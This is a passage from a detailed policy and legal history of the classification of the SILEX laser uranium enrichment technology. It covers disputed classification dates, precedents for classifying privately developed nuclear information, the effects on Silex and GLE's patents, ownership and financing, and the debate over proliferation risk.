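This account comes from one unnamed official, but Silex's later actions and statements support it. The company continued the project under both governments' rules, and in 2006 Goldsworthy told the parliamentary committee that he believed Silex was the most heavily regulated company in Australia, "and so we should be".

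The companies' agreement is weak evidence that the decision was right, or that they had much of a choice. By June 2001 the treaty had provided for Restricted Data for more than a year, and the two governments had finished their guide. USEC could not commercialise an enrichment process in the United States without the government's cooperation, and Silex could not build a plant at home. An objection would have put the project at risk and probably failed. We cannot tell whether an inventor with no American partner would have accepted the decision as readily. The "non-adversarial" process involved only the governments and the companies, so nobody represented scientists or members of the public who might have wanted to read about the technology.

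### 1996, 2000 or 2001?

Sources give different dates for the classification. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* (2006) dates it to 1996, after Silex signed its contract with USEC. The magazine took this from Greenpeace's *Secrets, lies and uranium enrichment* (2004), a report on the project at Lucas Heights. Global Laser Enrichment's company history lists the classification under 2000, together with the treaty. Silex says that the American and Australian governments classified the technology in June 2001.

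Silex is very probably right about the United States. In June 2001 DOE announced the classification as a decision by the Secretary, under a rule that had not existed in 1996. If DOE had formally classified SILEX five years earlier, the Secretary would have had no reason to do it again. In letters they exchanged in October 1999, Peacock and Stratford also treated the status of the information as undecided. The Australian safeguards office was still working with American officials to evaluate the project in 2000, though this is weaker evidence because the office was mainly discussing its own decision under Australian law.

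No document from the period suggests that the United States decided to classify SILEX in 1996, though it could have done so without publishing the decision, since DOE had no duty to announce such decisions before its 1997 rule took effect. Greenpeace, or whoever it relied on, most likely confused the contract with the classification. The doctrine that enrichment secrets are born classified does not support the 1996 date either, because some of the inventors' work came before the contract.

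The treaty came into force in May 2000, and in September the governments adopted security arrangements for transfers of "classified SILEX technology". Officials were clearly preparing to treat parts of the process as secret, but they still had to complete the joint guide and obtain the Secretary's decision.

The exact day on which each country classified SILEX is uncertain. The Secretary must have decided by 19 June 2001, when Mahaley signed the notice, but may have done so somewhat earlier. Australia decided between the middle of 2000, when its safeguards office was still expecting the decision, and 30 June 2001, when the office listed SILEX equipment as a controlled item. The company's date of June 2001 for both decisions is consistent with these documents.

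The formal date of classification may not have mattered much to the people working on SILEX. Inspectors were checking the company's security before either government had classified anything, and an official who followed DOE's presumption that new enrichment data are secret would have protected the information from the start. The date mattered more to people outside the project, who had no official announcement that parts of it were Restricted Data until June 2001.

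### Whose law bound the inventors?

Goldsworthy and Struve worked in Sydney, where Australian law bound them most clearly. Under the Safeguards Act, they needed the Australian government's permission to share associated technology, and Australian inspectors visited their laboratory. The Secretary of Energy's signature directly affected USEC, its employees and anyone else handling the information in the United States. It is doubtful that the signature could also have bound an Australian who stayed in Australia, but nobody had to test this because Australia cooperated.

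The treaty created duties for the two governments, which had to carry them out through their own laws, and did not bind the inventors directly. How much control the United States gained over the Sydney laboratory depended on where the information came from. If USEC sent an improvement to Sydney as Restricted Data, American officials could decide who saw it, and Australia had promised to enforce their conditions. If Silex sent its own data to USEC, Australia was the supplier and could impose conditions on the United States. The treaty's rules on transferred information did not apply to work that Silex did in Sydney and never sent abroad, which only Australian law governed.

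These distinctions would have been hard to maintain in a joint project, where an idea from one laboratory soon becomes part of the other's design. The joint classification guide made them less important, because officials in both countries were supposed to protect any fact it listed as secret to the same standard, whoever had discovered it. In effect, American and Australian officials decided together what the inventors could say, and each government enforced those decisions on its own territory.

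Australia had its own reasons for secrecy, and in that sense its consent was genuine. Its law was older than the project and would have applied even if Silex had found a partner in Japan or Europe. The safeguards office wrote that it would "have to" classify the technology if it proved practicable, and did not present this as a favour to the United States. Australia can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, although the secrecy rules would still apply afterwards.

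The United States had the stronger bargaining position because it had the customer, the capital and a place to build the plant. Australia could have refused the American conditions only by giving up the project, which was Silex's best chance of earning money from uranium enrichment. This helps explain why Silex and the Australian government both accepted the American category of Restricted Data.

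If Australia had refused anyway, the United States could still have classified whatever USEC already had and punished people in America who disclosed it. It could not have sent inspectors to Lucas Heights or vetted the staff there, and Australian officials would have decided whether Silex could publish its process. The United States claims that such information is secret whoever produces it, but it would have found that claim much harder to enforce against a laboratory in a country that had no law like the Safeguards Act, or whose government did not want to help.

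## Was SILEX the first private technology to be classified this way?

SILEX was not the first. Two officials who ran the US classification programme have each recalled another private technology that the government treated as Restricted Data, one of them about thirty years before SILEX. In the early 1960s the AEC also claimed authority over private research on the gas centrifuge. Few public records of these cases exist, which helps explain why well-informed people thought SILEX was the only case.

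When Steven Aftergood reported the decision in Secrecy News in June 2001, he wrote that the government had not used the Atomic Energy Act to classify information from outside government for over twenty years. He evidently thought that it had done so before. In a later issue, however, he called SILEX "a unique case" and, as far as he could determine, the "first and only time" that the government had used this authority.

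He then withdrew the claim in a Secrecy News correction, which quoted Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of DOE's Office of Classification. Weston-Dawkes knew offhand of at least one other case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology". AVLIS stands for atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of separating isotopes with lasers. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that some of the laser fusion technology developed by the private company KMS Fusion was also considered classified in the early 1970s, "a long time before SILEX".

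Both men spoke from memory, and neither offered a complete list. Weston-Dawkes added that his office had "a long history" of approaching people in the private sector whose work needed a classification review. There may well have been more cases than the two they named.

### Where the practice came from

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science, investigates the roots of the government's power over private information in his book *Restricted Data*. According to Aftergood's review, in FAS's *New Declassification Reforms Are Classified*, Wellerstein traces nuclear secrecy back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or to shortly before it. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which published Secrecy News.)

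The first controls on nuclear information in the United States were voluntary. In April 1940, according to a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, American scientists agreed not to publish papers that might help Germany. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading scientists in the field no longer appeared in American and British journals. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb.

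Once the Manhattan Project was under way, everyone who worked on it had to assign their inventions in the field to the government, so the question of whether private research could be classified did not arise. It first came up in 1947, when the AEC asked the Justice Department how far the new Atomic Energy Act extended. Attorney General Tom Clark saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic research, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the law to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about the origin of the information. The AEC passed his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, which took no action.

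The AEC avoided the problem through the 1950s by giving companies access to Restricted Data only if they signed a contract or an access agreement, either of which imposed its security rules. Companies therefore developed any new secrets under its control.

### The centrifuge companies

This arrangement came under strain in 1960, when several American companies asked to start work on the gas centrifuge. The AEC decided to cover the centrifuge under its access permit regulation, Part 25, which let companies see certain secret data if they followed its rules. AEC staff proposed that each company also share all its technical data with the agency and license its inventions for government use for a royalty.

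But a company that did not want the AEC's data had no reason to apply for a permit, and the staff noted that it would escape the rules. In November 1960 they proposed applying the regulation to centrifuge work whether or not a company wanted government information. Several companies objected, questioning the need for classification and the AEC's claim to their technical data. The AEC kept the requirement, clarified its wording, and put the amended regulation into effect in April 1961.

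Hewlett, the DOE historian, thought the AEC was implying by this that private research on the centrifuge would inevitably produce Restricted Data, even if the researchers had never seen an official secret. DOE later made the same claim about SILEX. But the AEC was regulating a whole subject, and Hewlett does not identify any particular company's invention that it classified. The centrifuge work is therefore a precedent for the claim of authority, but a weaker one for applying it to a specific private technology.

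By 1963 the AEC's classification staff doubted that Part 25 was enough. Some companies were developing devices that were meant for non-nuclear uses but could also help produce bomb material. A few of these companies had contracts abroad, and many of their engineers had worked on secret AEC projects. The staff thought that declassifying such devices would encourage proliferation, so they drafted a new regulation, Part 26, to tell the public plainly that private information could be Restricted Data. The 1964 draft covered information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in government atomic work, and from foreign sources.

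Under the same proposals, companies would have lost access to the AEC's centrifuge data. The AEC's own contractors had made much more progress than private industry, and the agency no longer saw a reason to share. Companies could have continued their own research, but they would have needed the AEC's permission to pass on the results. The staff also considered forbidding private people to share centrifuge secrets at all, but rejected this because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

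Part 26 never took effect. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress had given the AEC such a drastic power without expressly mentioning it. The AEC's lawyers argued from the Act's history that Congress had. The Justice Department eventually accepted the proposal on condition that the AEC remove its references to criminal penalties, and the AEC published a version for comment in 1967. Bar association lawyers and civil liberties groups attacked it, a revised version met many of the same objections, and in January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for more study. Hewlett treats this as the end of the attempt.

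At the start of the 1970s, the AEC believed that private enrichment research could be classified from the moment it was created, but it had not informed private inventors of this by regulation.

### KMS and laser fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, consulted the AEC about its work on controlled fusion. The company was exploring whether powerful lasers could start fusion reactions in small fuel pellets to produce energy. But the AEC saw possible applications in thermonuclear weapon design and regarded the information as born classified.

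The government learned of the work because the company came forward. Hewlett notes that Part 26 would have provided a way to handle the case. Without it, the AEC returned to its 1950s method of negotiating "no-cost" contracts, which gave it a legal basis for controlling who could receive the information. It did this even though its own lawyers had advised against the idea in 1967. They called a rule that forced private individuals into contracts "very unorthodox", thought negotiation "an inappropriate method of governing", and worried that contracts negotiated one at a time would treat people unequally.

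This method formally depends on the owner's agreement, because the owner must sign a contract. But an inventor cannot negotiate freely once officials have told him that his work is already secret. He can sign, stop work, or continue and risk a dispute with the government over a law whose scope is unclear. Silex was in a similar position three decades later.

In July 1970 Keith Allen Brueckner, a scientist at KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion, which the government classified as Restricted Data. That October the Patent Office also placed a secrecy order on the application. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows such orders, which withhold a patent and forbid disclosure, when an agency believes that publication would harm national security. The government lifted the order in October 1974, in line with an AEC classification guide.

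The Patent Office then refused Brueckner's claims, arguing that his invention was useful solely in an atomic weapon and therefore unpatentable under the Atomic Energy Act. DOE sided with Brueckner, and in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, an appeals court ruled for him because the invention had other uses.

Exactly when KMS's ideas became secret is as uncertain as it is for SILEX. A footnote in the House committee's report gives 1972 as the year the AEC classified the crucial concepts of laser fusion. This is hard to reconcile with a 1970 secrecy order, and "classified" may be a misprint for "declassified". Siebert told Aftergood that Wikipedia's account of the KMS case was "inaccurate in many ways", so popular accounts call for some caution.

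KMS is still the best-documented precedent for SILEX. A private company developed a new technology for its own purposes, and the government treated part of it as Restricted Data. However, the two cases fall under different parts of the statutory definition, because KMS's work might reveal information about weapon design, while SILEX was a way of producing special nuclear material.

If patent secrecy orders count as classification, SILEX was far from the first case. Between 1958 and 1978, the number of orders in force varied between about 4,100 and 6,100. Many covered inventions by the government or its contractors, but some covered the work of private inventors, whom the military's patent board called "John Does". Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, whereas Restricted Data can include information that no one has tried to patent.

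### The other laser process

The case Weston-Dawkes mentioned involved a technology closer to SILEX, since AVLIS also uses lasers to separate isotopes. But he did not name the owner or explain how the government found out about the technology, whether the owner consented, or what happened to the project afterwards.

DOE probably classified the private AVLIS-like process before SILEX. The SILEX notice was the first under DOE's 1997 rule, and Aftergood has since described 2001 as the most recent use of the classification power. If DOE had classified the AVLIS-like process later, there should be a second notice, unless officials handled it some other way. The case is good evidence that SILEX was not unique, because the head of the responsible office vouched for it, but it is almost no evidence of how DOE treated other inventors.

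### The AEC's 1972 notice

Weston-Dawkes also pointed Aftergood to an older document to show how the government had dealt with private researchers. The AEC published it on 1 August 1972 under the title "Novel Methods of Isotope Separation", according to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy's *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*.

The AEC addressed the notice to "any person" working on techniques for separating isotopes, not only to contractors or people with security clearances. A researcher had to notify the AEC whenever a separation process had been demonstrated. The AEC said this was "so the Commission can give him appropriate classification and reporting guidance".

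In 1972 the AEC therefore expected some private inventors to produce secrets, and wanted them to identify themselves. If enrichment secrets are born classified, an inventor must protect them from his first notes, but under the notice he reported only after a demonstration, which might come years later. In the meantime he could discuss secrets with colleagues, investors or foreign partners without any guidance. The AEC may have waited for a demonstration because it did not want to hear about every speculative idea, and an unproven process posed much less danger. Australia later took a similar approach when its safeguards office linked the formal classification of SILEX to evidence that the process was practicable.

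The notice also depended on researchers knowing about it, and it is unclear what would have happened to someone who ignored it. The AEC had just failed to produce a regulation on private Restricted Data, so a notice probably could not have imposed duties that Part 26 had not. A researcher who passed on Restricted Data might have broken the Atomic Energy Act with or without the notice.

The following year, the AEC amended Part 110, which covered unclassified work in foreign atomic energy programmes. The rule, published in the Federal Register (1973) on 5 September, loosened controls, although its title, "Information on Production of Special Nuclear Material", could suggest that it made the notice binding.

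US law required anyone who directly or indirectly helped to produce special nuclear material abroad to have the AEC's authorisation. The amended rule gave general permission to share unclassified information on the subject with people in any country if it was already public, appeared in certain patent applications, or would become public within 60 days. The AEC thought the change uncontroversial enough to put into effect without the usual 30-day wait.

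The rule did not require anyone to report a new process, and it did not mention the 1972 notice. Its permission would have helped someone who wanted to send a published paper to a foreign colleague, but it excluded Restricted Data. An inventor with a new enrichment method therefore could not safely rely on it without knowing whether the method was secret, which the AEC had offered in 1972 to tell inventors.

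### Secrets that outsiders worked out again

Aftergood's correction left out DOE's disputes with many writers over publications that the department thought contained secrets, most famously the *Progressive* magazine case of 1979. He argued that those disputes concerned information the government had already generated and classified, whereas SILEX and KMS were new inventions.

DOE also classified a paper by Dmitri Rotow, a student at Harvard, but he had based it on a government document. Rotow found the document, which was about a weapon design, in the public library at Los Alamos in May 1978. He went back a year later to find out for the American Civil Liberties Union how much weapons information was publicly available, and copied another document. A librarian who was watching him discovered that officials had declassified it by mistake.

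Representative Paul McCloskey told this story in his additional views to the House committee's report. He argued that Rotow and others had believed in good faith that their information was already public. DOE had also classified a letter in which four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator about the department's use of classification. It declassified the letter one day before a congressional hearing on the subject in March 1980.

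Officials talked of prosecution but did not follow through. According to McCloskey, DOE suspected that someone inside the department had leaked information to Rotow and two other private writers. The Justice Department and the FBI told Congress they had little hope of convicting private citizens, because they would have to prove that a writer intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe the information would be used to do so. In September 1980 the government announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the *Progressive* case. McCloskey reports no charge against Rotow.

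DOE therefore did classify a private person's work in 1978, without his agreement. But the secrets in Rotow's paper came from the government, and officials were trying to regain control of them. The SILEX information, by contrast, had never belonged to the United States.

This distinction is useful but imperfect. Someone may combine published facts into an idea that the government has never made public, without seeing a secret document. The government's lawyers conceded in the *Progressive* case that some of the Restricted Data in the article might be the author's original work. Aftergood seems to have changed how he counted. In 2001 he said the government had last used the power over twenty years earlier, which makes most sense if he was then including disputes like the *Progressive* case, which he later set aside.

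### What was new in 2001

SILEX was the first case in which DOE published a Federal Register notice that it had classified privately generated information. DOE had adopted the rule requiring such notices partly because public interest groups objected to the idea of private Restricted Data.

Earlier officials had no such duty. They could discuss an inventor's work with him, sign a contract or ask for a secrecy order, and people outside the project might never hear of it. It is therefore risky to conclude that a case was unique just because there are no public records of others.

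Global Laser Enrichment's description of SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under US law could still be true today, because the government lifted its secrecy order on Brueckner's patent application in 1974 and Weston-Dawkes did not say whether the AVLIS-like technology was still classified. SILEX may also have been the first such technology to come from abroad, but confirming that would require knowing who owned the AVLIS-like technology.

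Even now, the Federal Register may not include every case, because the rule does not cover work done under a government contract. If a company accepted a no-cost contract before producing its most sensitive results, as the AEC preferred in the 1970s, DOE could argue that it had no duty to announce anything.

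## What does classification change for a company that owns the technology?

Silex still owns its process, and its staff in Sydney are improving it, but neither Silex nor its licensee, GLE, can decide alone who may see the designs. According to Silex's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the company protects them with security fences, layered access control, round-the-clock cameras, armed patrols, a cybersecurity programme and vetting of all staff. Governments require much of this, including what Silex calls "trade-secret protocols".

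Security vetting makes it harder for Silex to replace people. The company relies on a few long-serving experts and lists losing them as a business risk. A new engineer needs a clearance before reading a predecessor's work. DOE normally grants its clearances only to US citizens, and the Australian government vets the people in Sydney under the SILEX Agreement of 1999. As a result, neither the American nor the Australian side of the project can recruit freely around the world.

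Secrecy also limits which suppliers the company can use. If a component's specification would reveal something secret, the company can only order it from a supplier with a clearance. This is probably one reason GLE has set up a classified factory at its headquarters in Wilmington, North Carolina, although it also wants to bring manufacturing to the United States for commercial reasons.

### Foreign owners of an American secret

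A company that holds American nuclear secrets needs a facility clearance. Before granting one, officials must be satisfied that foreign owners cannot use their position to obtain the secrets or interfere with the work. The usual remedies include putting cleared American citizens on the company's board and limiting what the foreign parent may ask for.

GLE has had no American owners since January 2021, when Silex took 51 per cent and the Canadian uranium company Cameco took 49 per cent. Both owners are subject to rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, which the NRC and DOE administer. Silex therefore counts as a foreign influence on GLE, even though its scientists invented the process GLE is trying to use. The treaty lets Silex work with the technology, so the restrictions mainly concern its control over GLE.

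Silex told its shareholders that the rules generally support GLE's business, but that the US government's interests may not always match those of GLE or its owners. It said this could cause "frustrations or delays" and reduce GLE's value, but gave no example.

The rules also mean that Silex can sell the business only to a buyer whom American officials will accept, even if someone else offers more. Cameco, for example, has an option to buy another 26 per cent of GLE from Silex at fair market value, which would raise its share to 75 per cent. The option lasts until about April 2028, and Cameco can use it only if the US government approves.

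### Patents

Secrecy News (2001) identified the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, both of which affect patents, as the only laws under which the US government claims national security control over private information.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing bomb material or solely in weapons. Congress dropped the ban on production methods in 1954, so a new enrichment process can qualify for a patent. But anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material must send DOE a complete description within 180 days of realising it has that use, unless they apply for a patent in that time. The Patent Office has to show DOE any application in the field, so DOE should learn of the invention either way.

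DOE can ask for a secrecy order on a patent application, like the one on Keith Brueckner's laser fusion application in 1970. An order lasts for up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An applicant who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and face a fine or up to two years in prison. Applicants whose patents the government withholds can claim compensation for the resulting damage.

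Silex says it "is not permitted to apply" for a patent because the American and Australian governments have classified the use of SILEX for uranium. American law lets inventors file secret applications and wait, as Brueckner did, so the ban may come from Australian law, under which officials can make such an application lapse, or from the two governments' joint arrangements. A company that never applies receives no secrecy order, so it has no claim to compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act. Wald wrote in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* that Silex "holds the patent", but this conflicts with the company's account.

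Silex also cannot patent variants of the technology for other elements if they overlap with the secret part. In June 2026 it finished building a plant in Sydney to enrich silicon for quantum computers, and it expects to produce its first samples in early 2027. Silicon has no use as bomb material, but Silex may be unable to patent some of the plant's methods because they also work on uranium.

Losing patent protection may have harmed Silex less than expected. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so one filed in 1996 would have expired in 2016, long before any plant could earn money from the technology. A trade secret has no expiry date. GLE has agreed to pay Silex a perpetual royalty of at least 7 per cent of its enrichment revenue from SILEX. With an American patent, Silex could not have collected royalties for use after the patent expired.

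A trade secret gives no protection against someone who independently invents the same thing. A patent would have let Silex sue that person. The government's secrecy rules punish leaks, but they do not give Silex a monopoly.

### What shareholders can know

Silex trades on the Australian stock exchange, which requires companies to promptly disclose any information that would affect their share price. The rule has exceptions for confidential information, including trade secrets and information that a company could not lawfully disclose. Silex's investors therefore have to judge the technology without seeing its most important details.

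Silex reports its progress on the technology readiness scale that DOE uses, which runs from one (basic principles) to nine (full commercial operation). In October 2025 it announced that SILEX had reached level six, a large-scale demonstration in a pilot plant. Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026) says that an independent "leading Fortune 1000 technology provider", which it does not name, made the assessment. The update promises much higher efficiency than centrifuges but gives no measurements of how well the process separates isotopes or how much energy it uses.

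GLE paid Silex US$5 million for reaching the milestone, so an outsider can check that the assessment had consequences. But Silex owns most of GLE, which makes the payment weaker evidence than one from an independent customer would be. Cameco's conduct is more informative, because it has access to the project as a part-owner and agreed in September 2026 to buy all the future output of GLE's planned plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026).

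Classification only partly explains the lack of figures. Companies rarely publish the performance of an unfinished product, and Wald found that GLE would not say what its plant would cost either, although that information was not classified.

Classification does not seem to have deterred investors. In August 2025, before the validation, Silex raised A$130 million from institutions and about A$19 million from existing shareholders. The news that hurt the company most was its public announcement in January 2026 that DOE had not chosen GLE for a US$900 million award to support enrichment. The shares stood at A$9.75 at the time, and InvestSMART (2026) later listed them at A$5.28, though other news will have affected the price too.

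### From USEC to Paducah

When USEC withdrew in 2003 to concentrate on centrifuges, Silex lost its only partner for uranium. It found another in 2006, when the American company General Electric took an exclusive worldwide licence and set up the business that became GLE. Hitachi and Cameco later joined as minority owners.

The new partners expected to enter the market at a good time. Silex (2007) told shareholders that SILEX would have a "window of opportunity" because up to 40 per cent of the world's enrichment supply might disappear after 2013, and a serious shortage could follow around 2015.

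GLE applied for a licence to build a commercial plant at Wilmington in 2009. While the NRC was reviewing the application, the Fukushima accident of March 2011 led Japan to shut down its reactors, and demand for enriched uranium fell. The NRC granted the licence in September 2012. According to Wald, it allowed GLE to enrich uranium to 8 per cent and produce 6 million separative work units a year. A separative work unit (SWU) is the industry's measure of enrichment effort.

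GLE never built the plant. World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence* attributes this to poor market conditions. By the year Silex had expected a shortage, its chair was thanking shareholders for their patience in a "difficult period", though Silex (2015) still called a recovery "inevitable". In 2016 GLE signed a contract with DOE for the future purchase of more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment, most of it stored at Paducah. Old diffusion plants left a fair amount of uranium-235 in this material, and GLE plans to use lasers to recover it.

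General Electric and Hitachi wanted to leave GLE, and finding a new ownership structure took years. Silex (2019) described its efforts as "preserving value and optionality" in a weak market while it restructured the licensee. The present owners took over GLE in January 2021. A year later Russia, which supplied about 44 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, invaded Ukraine, and Western power companies began looking for other suppliers. Prices rose, and GLE revived its plans for a commercial plant, this time in Kentucky, where it bought land beside the old diffusion plant at Paducah in November 2024.

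The NRC accepted GLE's application for formal review in August 2025 and granted the licence on 30 November 2026. The agency says it finished the review in 16 months, two months ahead of schedule and twice as fast as its past reviews of commercial enrichment plants (NRC, 2026). Silex had not expected a decision until early 2027.

The licence permits GLE to produce up to 2,000 tonnes a year of natural-grade uranium from the depleted stockpile, and up to 6 million SWU of enrichment. It allows enrichment up to 8 per cent, according to Goldsworthy's statement in World Nuclear News. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, calculated that 6 million SWU is 47 per cent of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. GLE has the same enrichment limits in Kentucky as it had under its 2012 licence in North Carolina. Silex also hopes to make fuel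 enriched to about 20 per cent for new kinds of reactor, but this would need further approval.

GLE and its owners have not yet made a final investment decision. They hope to start production by 2030.

### A company preparing to become secret

LIS Technologies, a start-up in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is at a much earlier stage. It was founded in 2023 to revive CRISLA, a laser enrichment process that its co-founder Jeff Eerkens developed. Work on the process stopped in 1993. Unlike SILEX, CRISLA has a public patent, but the company's executives said in Science Times that they expected this to change.

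Jay Yu, the company's president, said that once the company showed it could enrich uranium in "practical quantities", the government would "put security measures around us" and the technology and the patent would "be removed from the public domain". Christo Liebenberg, another co-founder, supported this because a foreign government might otherwise use the process for weapons. He said the company was turning its building into a facility for secret Restricted Data and applying for Q clearances, DOE's higher level of clearance, for all its technical staff and managers.

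Under the born-classified doctrine, new results about enriching uranium are presumptively Restricted Data when the company produces them, however well the process works. Yu expected the government to classify the process after a successful demonstration, much as Australian officials did with SILEX, so his account of the law is only partly right. The government cannot make a published patent secret in practice, because secrecy orders do not apply to patents already granted and anyone may have copied the text. Officials could protect the company's later improvements, which are probably worth more.

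LIS Technologies has had to satisfy the NRC in stages. In March 2025 it announced that it had received a "non-possessing" facility clearance, which let key employees apply for security clearances but did not yet let the company keep classified material on its premises (LIS Technologies, 2025). On 11 February 2026 it sent the NRC a plan for a "closed area", a controlled space for classified work that does not fit in a safe. The NRC asked for more details in June (*Request for Additional Information Regarding Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, 2026) and had approved the plan by 15 October, when the company announced the decision (LIS Technologies, 2026).

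The approval took about eight months, but the company was doing other work at the same time. It obtained a Tennessee licence for radioactive material in December 2025 and received its first uranium for testing in October 2026. These dates do not show whether the security review delayed the tests.

By June 2026 the NRC was writing about "classified matter" associated with LIS Technologies' laser process, while the company's press releases in October still advertised the technology as "patented". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the original idea may be public and the current design secret. The public may never see a notice like the one for SILEX, because LIS Technologies has a contract under DOE's enriched uranium purchasing programme and DOE might treat the work as done for the government.

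Despite the prospect of classification, the company announced in January 2026 that it would build a US$1.38 billion commercial plant in Oak Ridge, according to Nuclear News' *LIS Technologies to invest $1.38B in Oak Ridge* (2026). It also presents itself as the only developer with a laser enrichment process of US origin, a selling point against GLE, whose owners are Australian and Canadian.

### What the owners gain

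Classification protects the owners as well as restricting them. Someone who leaks SILEX data may face criminal prosecution, whereas most companies that lose a trade secret have to find the thief and sue. Governments also inspect the company's security, and there are no SILEX patents for foreign competitors to read.

Classification does not keep other companies out of the market. LIS Technologies can develop its own laser process under the same rules. The effort of obtaining clearances may discourage some newcomers, which would help GLE, but GLE needs clearances too.

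Classification is a less likely explanation for the government's financial support. GLE has exclusive access to the depleted uranium at Paducah, and DOE selected it in January 2026 for US$28.5 million to develop the technology. Kentucky and the local county have provisionally offered up to US$98.9 million in tax and other incentives if GLE meets investment and job targets. But the government supports GLE because it wants more American nuclear fuel and less from Russia. DOE has given far more to other companies, including Orano and American Centrifuge Operating, which use centrifuges. If classification had attracted the support, GLE would probably have done better against these companies.

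Silex's main gain is access to the American market. Without the treaty and its secrecy rules, the US government would not have let an Australian company share enrichment technology with American partners. Silex could not legally build a plant in Australia, so this access was worth more to its uranium business than a patent.

### How much delay did secrecy cause?

Twenty-five years after the classification, no SILEX plant produces uranium commercially. The dates suggest that markets and engineering, rather than secrecy, caused most of the delay.

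GLE had a licence for the Wilmington plant and did not use it, so neither the NRC nor the classification rules prevented it from building at that point. A faster review might have produced a licence before Fukushima, but GLE was not ready to build then. An independent assessor did not confirm that the process worked in a large pilot plant until 2025, 13 years after the NRC licensed a commercial plant.

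Secrecy does not prevent a company from building a plant when the technology is mature and customers are willing to pay. Centrifuge designs are also secret, yet Urenco, the European company that grew out of the Tripartite project, opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010. CRISLA, by contrast, had a public patent and still failed commercially in 1993. Liebenberg, a co-founder, blamed cheap Russian uranium, which flooded the market after the Soviet Union collapsed. He had a reason to blame the market rather than the technology, but low prices also hurt the rest of the industry.

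Secrecy probably slowed Silex's search for partners. When USEC left, the treaty's limits on sharing meant that Silex could not simply take its results to a company in Japan or France. The search for a new licensee took three years, perhaps partly because few candidates were eligible. Secrecy probably slowed the change of ownership completed in January 2021 as well, since two foreign companies were taking over a business that held American secrets. But the poor market also made GLE hard to sell, and the available dates do not show how much of the delay each cause produced.

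The effect on engineering is the hardest to judge. Cleared teams cannot publish their problems to get help from outside experts, and they recruit from a smaller pool, which must have slowed the work somewhat. But General Electric and its partners also had little reason to spend heavily on development while prices were low, and progress sped up once prices recovered.

GLE still needs money and more engineering work. It has to demonstrate full-scale equipment and complete a feasibility study. In August 2026 it was still defining the study's scope with its owners. Mercer puts the cost of the plant at US$1.76 billion. Silex, which owns just over half of GLE, had about A$181 million in cash and deposits at the end of June.

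## Has classification kept laser enrichment from spreading?

No country appears to have copied SILEX since 2001, which is what American and Australian officials wanted. When DOE officials consider releasing nuclear data, they ask whether publication would help an adversary develop its own nuclear capability, according to Aftergood's *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* (2012).

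It is much harder to say how much secrecy has limited the spread of laser enrichment, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the two governments had let Silex publish its designs. Other countries might have built laser plants by now, or they might have read the designs and lost interest, as USEC did in 2003 when it decided the process would cost too much to commercialise.

In Hoy's 2013 television report, Goldsworthy predicted that the technology would not "proliferate at all" because it would stay under tight guard. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was sceptical because the secret of the atomic bomb had got out despite tight wartime security.

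### The case against a commercial plant

Arms-control specialists feared that a government could hide a laser plant more easily than a centrifuge plant. "We're on the verge of a new route to the bomb," said Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had advised Bill Clinton, AFP (2011) reported. In 2010 the economist Linda Cohen and the physicist Francis Slakey argued in Nature that the benefits did not justify the risk, according to UC Irvine's *Risks outweigh rewards of uranium enrichment innovation, study says* (2010). Slakey later calculated that SILEX would save an American household at most $1.85 a month on electricity, even if it captured the whole US market, as Physics Today reported in *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012).

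In a 2012 article excerpted in *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012), the centrifuge specialist R. Scott Kemp predicted that "sensitive information will leak, and more states will become interested in SILEX". Classification is a defence against leaks, but it does not stop an interested country from doing its own laser research.

Ryan Snyder published a much fuller assessment in 2016. He had no access to SILEX's designs, so he began with the physics of a kind of laser separation that SILEX may use, according to *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), Science & Global Security's summary of his article. He then modelled a hypothetical plant able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year, and considered how much space, energy and technical skill it would need. He preliminarily concluded that it might need less of all three than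 a comparable centrifuge plant.

The conclusion about skill is the most important and the hardest to establish from a model. Much of the difficulty in a new industrial process is making the equipment run reliably, and Snyder had no working plant to examine. Snyder could model a plausible laser plant from unclassified information, but no one could use that information to check whether SILEX resembled it. The journal's editors concluded that SILEX needed a formal public assessment by people with access to the actual design information.

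### The industry's reply

The companies answered that laser enrichment was too difficult for the countries that worried the critics. GE-Hitachi, which then controlled GLE, commissioned an assessment in 2010 but did not release it. According to *Closely Held Report Discounts Proliferation Risk of Lasers for Making Nuclear Fuel* (Grossman, 2012), the reviewers thought SILEX was beyond the technical ability of "most proliferation states" and all terrorist groups, and no more likely to spread than centrifuges. *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* (The National Interest, 2013) cited another reader of the document, who quoted the reviewers as calling technical difficulty the "single greatest barrier".

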